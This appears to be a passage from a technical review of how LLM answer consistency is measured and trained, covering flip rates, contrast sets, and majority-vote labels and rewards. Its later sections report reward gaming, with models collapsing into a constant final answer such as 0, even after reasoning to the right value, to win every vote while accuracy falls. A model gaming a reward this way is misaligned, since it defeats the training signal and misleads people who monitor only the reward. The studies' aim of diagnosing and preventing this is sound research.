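To test for both failures, an evaluator needs the flip rate under answer-preserving changes, which should be low, and the rate of correct changes under answer-changing edits, which should be high. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this combination to look for memorized answers. A model that relies on memory should keep its old answer after a small edit that changes the meaning, and may fail when a paraphrase hides the familiar wording. A model that works out the answer should adapt to the edit and ignore the paraphrase. The answer-changing edit is more informative because memorized answers can survive rewording, so a low flip rate does not rule out memorization.

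A *contrast set* applies this idea to individual test questions by grouping a question with slightly edited versions, most of which have a different correct answer. Gardner and others proposed contrast sets in 2020, and Welbl and colleagues cite that work as part of the same effort to stop models from succeeding with shallow shortcuts. A strict scoring rule gives credit only if the model answers every version correctly, so a model that gives one answer to everything scores zero on any set whose correct answers differ. As with the any-flip rate, the score depends on how many versions each set contains.

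Edits also differ in how strongly they call for a new answer. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, rated each edit to a multiple-choice question from 0 to 3. At strength 0, the edit does not affect the reasoning that leads to the answer. At strength 3, it clearly shifts support to a different option. They then computed a separate rate for each strength s:

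FR(s) = (number of edits of strength s after which the answer changes) / (number of edits of strength s)

They call this a flip rate at every strength, but only changes at the lowest strength are unwanted. At strength 3, the answer ought to change. They therefore want a low FR(0) and a high FR(3), and they use the difference as an overall score. On a set of school science questions, Llama-3-8B had an FR(3) of 84% and a difference of 68.5 points, which puts its FR(0) at about 15%. On questions about sports, Llama-3.2-3B had a difference of only 12.6 points, so it changed its answer after strong edits only slightly more often than after trivial ones. Le and colleagues suggest that some of the sports questions may have been in its training data. All four models they tested are now old and small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

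Rating the strength of an edit requires looking at what the question asks. Le and colleagues tried using the distance between numerical representations of the texts before and after the edit, a common measure of difference in meaning. For edits to questions, this distance had a correlation of −0.10 with human ratings of strength, too weak to be useful. Tramèr and colleagues found the same difficulty with digits, where the size of a change was a poor guide to whether the correct answer had changed. Gemini 3 Flash, which received the question and the rating rules, reached a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings. It still makes mistakes, and if it rates a strong edit as weak, a model that correctly changes its answer will be wrongly counted as having flipped.

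Le and colleagues also found a weakness in earlier tests when they examined an existing collection of edits to models' written reasoning, each of which inserted a mistake into one step. More than half of these edits were rated 0 or 1 for strength, so an evaluator who counted every unchanged answer as a failure would have blamed the models for ignoring edits that gave them little reason to change.

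FR(3) counts any change of answer, whether or not the new answer is right. If an edit makes B the correct option and the model switches from A to C, FR(3) records a success. Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. When an edit reverses the correct answer, a model that keeps its answer must be wrong on exactly one of the two versions. A model that changes its answer is either right on both or wrong on both. The error rate over the two versions is therefore:

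error rate = share of unchanged answers / 2 + share of pairs in which both answers are wrong

This has the same form as the formula for flips under rewording, with unchanged answers replacing changed ones. Here too, only the second term requires an answer key.

The table uses the clinic example to show what each figure can detect. Each row describes a possible model, tested on notes that record both signs. A correct change means the model answers "refer" before someone deletes the stiff neck from the note and "don't refer" afterwards.

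| | Answer changes after rewording | Answer changes after deleting stiff neck | Correct changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the right rule | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Checks only for fever | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answers "refer" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always gives the opposite of the right answer | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The flip rate separates only the coin-tossing model from the others. Counting any change in the answer after the edit exposes the model that checks only for fever, but it gives the model that is always wrong the same perfect score as the model that follows the rule. The evaluator can tell those two apart by counting only correct changes. The table doesn't separate the fever model from the one that always answers "refer". To separate them, the evaluator would have to delete the fever as well.

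An unchanged answer can be correct after an edit if the model was wrong before it. Suppose the correct option is A, the model picks B, and the edit makes B correct. Keeping B is now right, but a count of changes would record it as a failure to respond. The matched X-ray swaps avoided this by using only questions the model had first answered correctly. That restriction can leave few questions for an inaccurate model, and those may be its easiest, so the evaluator should also report how many remain.

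## What happens when flips are reduced on purpose

Training a model to flip less does not necessarily make it more accurate, even though the more stable existing models are usually the more accurate ones. A model that gives the same answer to every question never flips, and training that rewards only agreement does not favor right answers over wrong ones. In practice, such training often raises accuracy at first, because a model's most common answer to a question tends to be right. If the training goes on too long, the model can end up giving the same answer to every question.

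Methods that don't retrain the model have had mixed results. Combining option orders removed many flips, but the model still consistently chose a wrong option on some questions. Suppressing one feature in MedGemma reduced flips but slightly lowered accuracy. Retraining can change a model far more than either method.

### Training on the majority answer

Hejabi and colleagues designed Flip-Flop Consistency to reduce flips without using the correct answers. For several wordings of each question, the method computes the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. If the same answer is most probable under more than half of the wordings, it becomes the training label for all of them. Otherwise, the method skips the question.

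Suppose the X-ray model answers "no" to three wordings of the pneumothorax question and "yes" to the fourth, so the label is "no". Training raises the probability of "no" under all four wordings. It also averages the probabilities from the wordings that favoured "no" by the widest margins and pulls the other wordings' probabilities towards that average, more strongly if they gave "no" a much lower probability. This corrects the fourth answer if the lung is healthy, but if the lung has collapsed, it removes the only right answer and the question goes from flipping to stable-wrong.

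Training a model to give its majority answer under every wording can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the majority answer is right. For example, a model might answer 100 yes-or-no questions in four wordings each. If it is right under three wordings on 60 of them and under only one on the other 40, its accuracy is (60 × 3 + 40 × 1) / 400 = 55%. Making every answer match the majority raises accuracy to 60%. But if the majority is right on only 40 questions and wrong on 60, the same training lowers accuracy from 45% to 40%. In both cases, the any-flip rate falls from 100% to zero.

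Hejabi and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 wordings per question. The tasks included deciding whether one sentence follows from another, choosing the best ending for a story, working out what a pronoun refers to, and judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The researchers measured F1 as well as agreement between pairs of wordings. For a yes-or-no task, F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true "yes" cases that it finds:

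F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They reported F1 to catch models that are consistent only because they predict the same label for every input. A model that predicts "no" for every patient has a recall of zero, and so an F1 of zero, however high its accuracy.

On average, Qwen's agreement rose by 11.6 percentage points and its F1 by 8.9 points, while Llama's rose by 14.2 and 8.0 points. Results varied widely across datasets.

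| Model and task | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sentence endings (HellaSwag) | 50.9 | 77.0 | 35.4 | 70.3 |
| Qwen, word meanings (WiC) | 85.0 | 87.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama, whether a sentence follows (ANLI R3) | 45.1 | 65.7 | 29.0 | 31.4 |
| Llama, what a word refers to (WinoGrande) | 80.9 | 98.9 | 52.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama, word meanings (WiC) | 59.5 | 65.1 | 35.4 | 29.8 |

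On HellaSwag, Qwen's F1 doubled as it became more consistent. On ANLI R3, Llama's agreement rose by 21 points but its F1 rose by only 2, and on word meanings both models became more consistent while their F1 fell. Qwen's high agreement and very low F1 on word meanings before training suggest that it was already giving the same answer to nearly every question, so training on the majority label mostly reinforced this. On WinoGrande, Llama ended up with almost no flips but an F1 of only 67, so nearly all of its remaining errors must occur in every wording of a question.

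The quality of the majority labels explains much of this variation. Before training, Qwen had a strict majority on 93.9% of the validation questions, and the average F1 of those majority answers was 59.5. The labels were least reliable on three datasets, including the one on word meanings, and Qwen's F1 barely changed or fell on all three. A developer without correct answers could not have identified these datasets in advance.

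Hejabi and colleagues used no correct answers during training, but they selected models by their F1 on labelled validation questions, which could have screened out versions that had become more consistent but less accurate. Still, the gains extended beyond the training questions. When they trained Qwen on one dataset and tested it on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 pairings and agreement rose in 64. They did not train on the three datasets with the worst labels, so these figures cover cases where the majority answer is a reasonable guide.

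An earlier method, swarm distillation, worked much less well. It trains the model to move its predictions for all the wordings towards their average, regardless of confidence. In the same tests on Qwen, it lowered agreement by 0.4 points and raised F1 by 1.4.

### Rewarding agreement between samples

In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches a known solution and 0 if it doesn't. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced the known solution with a vote. Their model answered each problem 32 times, and each response with the most common final answer earned a reward of 1.

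This method rewards agreement across repeated samples of the same question, not across different versions of an input, so it affects the noise floor more directly than the flip rate. It has the same weakness as training on the majority wording, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the majority is right.

Suppose 24 of the 32 samples end in "12" and the rest end in other answers. The average reward is 0.75. Training compares each reward with this average, so it makes "12" more probable and the other answers less probable. If all 32 samples end in "12", every reward equals the average and the vote no longer changes the model, even if 12 is wrong.

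Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on three collections of problems and tested it on other competition problems. With two of the collections, training on voted answers reached about the same peak accuracy as training on the true answers. The third collection, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. With it, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers, peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps at three quarters of the level that true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. With each collection, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training.

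The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. The model's responses became nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Training on MATH, one of the easier collections, led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the problems.

Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving a constant answer is an optimal strategy under this reward. If every sampled answer is 0, then 0 wins every vote and every sample gets the maximum reward of 1, which is easier than solving the problems.

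A model can also earn the maximum reward by settling on a separate answer for each problem. This happened when the researchers trained a model on just 30 competition problems. It gave the same answer in every sample for nearly every problem, yet its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few problems, its votes quickly became unanimous and the reward then stopped changing the model. With a large collection, the model keeps encountering new problems on which its votes are split, so the reward continues to train it towards agreement.

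The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks. Checking accuracy on 1% of DAPO was enough to find the peak, but this requires correct answers for those roughly 170 problems. The researchers also had the original model vote once on every problem and kept those labels fixed. Training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy, because giving the same answer to every problem now earned a reward only where the label happened to match. Training on only the third of the problems with the clearest majorities also prevented the collapse through three passes over the data.

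### The right result and the wrong answer

A model can give the same final answer to every problem even while it still solves the problems in its reasoning. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* after training Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority-vote rewards for 846 steps. The model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque against friction. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both problems. All the other samples also ended in 0, so both responses matched the majority and earned the full reward.

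Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already warned that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. They proposed rewarding a response when its intermediate steps make its own final answer more probable than the answers other samples reached. This method could penalize the sugar response as long as some samples still answered 68.4, because the reasoning in that response leads to 68.4, not 0. But once every sample answers 0, the formula has no other answer to compare and rates every response as fully consistent. They also add a bonus for exploring less probable reasoning, meant to keep the answers varied.

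Early gains from voting also depend on the model. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B got worse at mathematics while its reward rose, and only a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics made lasting gains. Voting worked for a Llama model after the researchers trained it on worked solutions to mathematics problems, and worked better still when they had also trained it on a large amount of mathematical text.

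### When wrong votes cancel out

Training on majority answers works surprisingly well, given that many of them are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They calculated how a training step would change a model with rewards from majority votes and with rewards from true answers, using the same responses. They compared the two changes by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

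Even two updates based on true answers don't fully agree if they come from different questions. On five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, the cosine between two such updates ranged from 0.37 to 0.84. Replacing the true answers on one side with majority votes made little difference. For Qwen3-4B, for example, the cosine was 0.600 with votes and 0.606 without. After correcting for the variation between sets of questions, the researchers estimated cosines between 0.997 and 1.013, and every 95% interval included 1. (Sampling error can push an estimate above 1.)

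Every question in a batch adjusts the same parameters, so the label on one question has little effect on how the model later answers it. With about 100 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. The researchers estimated that, among 76 questions where the majority vote was wrong, a training step based on votes still made the right answer more likely on 82%, because the other questions in the batch outweighed the wrong label.

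The wrong labels could still do harm if they all pushed the model in the same direction. Suppose each question moves the model one unit in a useful direction, and each wrong label also moves it one unit sideways. If the sideways errors are unrelated, some point left and others right, so they mostly cancel and typically add up to the square root of their number. If they all point left, their sum equals their number. The table assumes that a quarter of the labels are wrong.

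| Questions | Wrong labels | Useful movement | Sideways, unrelated errors | Sideways, shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 100 | about 5 (5%) | 25 (25%) |
| 400 | 100 | 400 | about 10 (2.5%) | 100 (25%) |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 | about 50 (0.5%) | 2,500 (25%) |

Adding questions reduces the effect of unrelated errors, but not of errors that push the result in the same direction. The damage therefore depends more on whether the errors push the same way than on how many there are.

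Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards from true answers. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the corrected cosine was 1.01, so the expected direction hadn't changed. When they reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as right, the cosine fell to 0.29. With 31% reversed by this rule, it was −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly against the direction given by the true answers. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the same responses, and its errors had no more in common than those from a random reward.

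Rahman and colleagues' results partly agree with this, but they also show that the number of wrong labels eventually matters. They replaced some of the correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer to the same question. Corrupting up to 30% of the labels did little harm in most settings. With 50% corrupted, Llama did worse on mathematics and science, while Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on the same subjects.

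Cancellation may also explain why voting can work early in training and fail later. If 0 wins the vote on both the sugar problem and the wheel problem, both wrong labels push the model towards answering 0, and more problems of this kind strengthen the push. This explanation of the collapse is plausible, but Wilson and colleagues did not track a model through a collapse.

Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, Qwen3-4B, for only about 20 steps of 256 questions each, or about 5,100 questions in total. The model that collapsed on DAPO was trained on 16 questions per step, and its accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. Wilson and colleagues may have stopped training too early to see a collapse. Their model's choice of words became sharply more random after step 15, which they did not analyse, though at step 20 it was still far more accurate than before training.

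Training on votes and training on true answers also produced different models, even though the individual updates pointed in the same direction. The researchers tested both models on 500 mathematics problems after 20 steps, scoring single responses and the majority answer among 64 responses.

| Gain over the untrained model (points) | Trained on votes | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single response | 23.7 | 26.2 |
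| Accuracy of the majority answer | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Training on votes produced 90% of the gain in single-response accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-answer accuracy. It mostly made the model give its most common answer more often, and did much less to correct that answer when it was wrong. Still, of 66 hard problems where the untrained model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after training, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

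The gap between agreement and correctness also began to widen within those 20 steps. On the training problems, the average vote reward started 9 points above the true accuracy. This gap grew to 15 points when the model trained on votes but stayed at 9 to 10 points when it trained on true answers. Across steps 3 to 11, the errors in the updates added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The effect was small, but it would matter more in a longer run.

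The two studies differ on whether fixed labels make training less effective. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels, taken from the untrained model's votes, were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but gave far less of the update that true answers would give. Shafayat and colleagues got similar final accuracy with fixed labels and fresh votes. The studies used different models and measured different things, so it is unclear how much a developer loses by fixing the labels to prevent a collapse.

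### Voting across rewordings

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for giving the same answer when a question is reworded. A vote among repeated samples of a single wording does not test this. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, rephrased every training question. The model being trained answered each wording eight times, and the majority answer to one wording became the label for the other.

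One of their problems asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a fraction that simplifies to 109/33. Suppose 142 wins the vote on the original wording, but on the rephrased one the model subtracts instead of adding in most samples, so 76 wins. Responses to the original wording are then rewarded only if they answer 76, and responses to the rephrased one only if they answer 142. The model cannot earn the full reward until it gives the same answer to both wordings.

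On the MATH problems, plain voting collapsed but crossed voting stayed stable throughout training. On the DAPO problems, both collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because MATH questions can be rephrased in more varied ways. A model that answers 0 to every question still earns the full reward under crossed voting, because 0 wins the vote on both wordings.

They also compared the accuracy of the models trained on MATH. One comparison used plain voting on both wordings, and each wording kept its own majority label. This separates the effect of crossing the labels from the effect of having more varied questions.

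| Accuracy after training on MATH (%) | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, AMC | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting, original wording | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 46.8 | 78.8 | 20.5 |
| Plain voting, both wordings | 80.2 | 93.5 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 80.5 | 21.8 |
| Crossed voting | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 50.2 | 79.5 | 23.8 |

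Training on both wordings helped even without crossing the labels. Crossing them added between 0.2 and 2.2 points in five of the six comparisons and subtracted 1.1 points in the other. Most of these differences are small enough that repeating the training could change them.

A second version of Co-rewarding uses only the original wording but takes the votes from a slowly updated copy of the model. At each step, the copy moves a small part of the way towards the current model, 1% at the start of training and 0.01% by the end. If the model suddenly starts answering 0 to every question, the copy still votes for its older answers, so the model gets almost no reward for the switch.

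This version stayed stable on both MATH and DAPO. The DAPO runs lasted about 300 steps of 128 questions, several times as many questions as the model in the earlier study had seen by the time its accuracy peaked. On the fraction problem, a model trained with plain voting worked out 142 and then answered 0, while models trained with either version of Co-rewarding answered 142. The slow copy makes the constant answer harder to reach, but if the copy adopted that answer, the votes would reward it from then on.

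Training on true answers still worked clearly better for hard problems. After training on DAPO, Qwen3-8B solved 24.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American competition, when it trained on true answers, 16.4% with votes from the slow copy, and 11.3% with plain voting. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, training on the slow copy's votes gave 94.0% and training on true answers gave 87.2%, so labels from a vote can be good enough when the model can already solve most of the problems.
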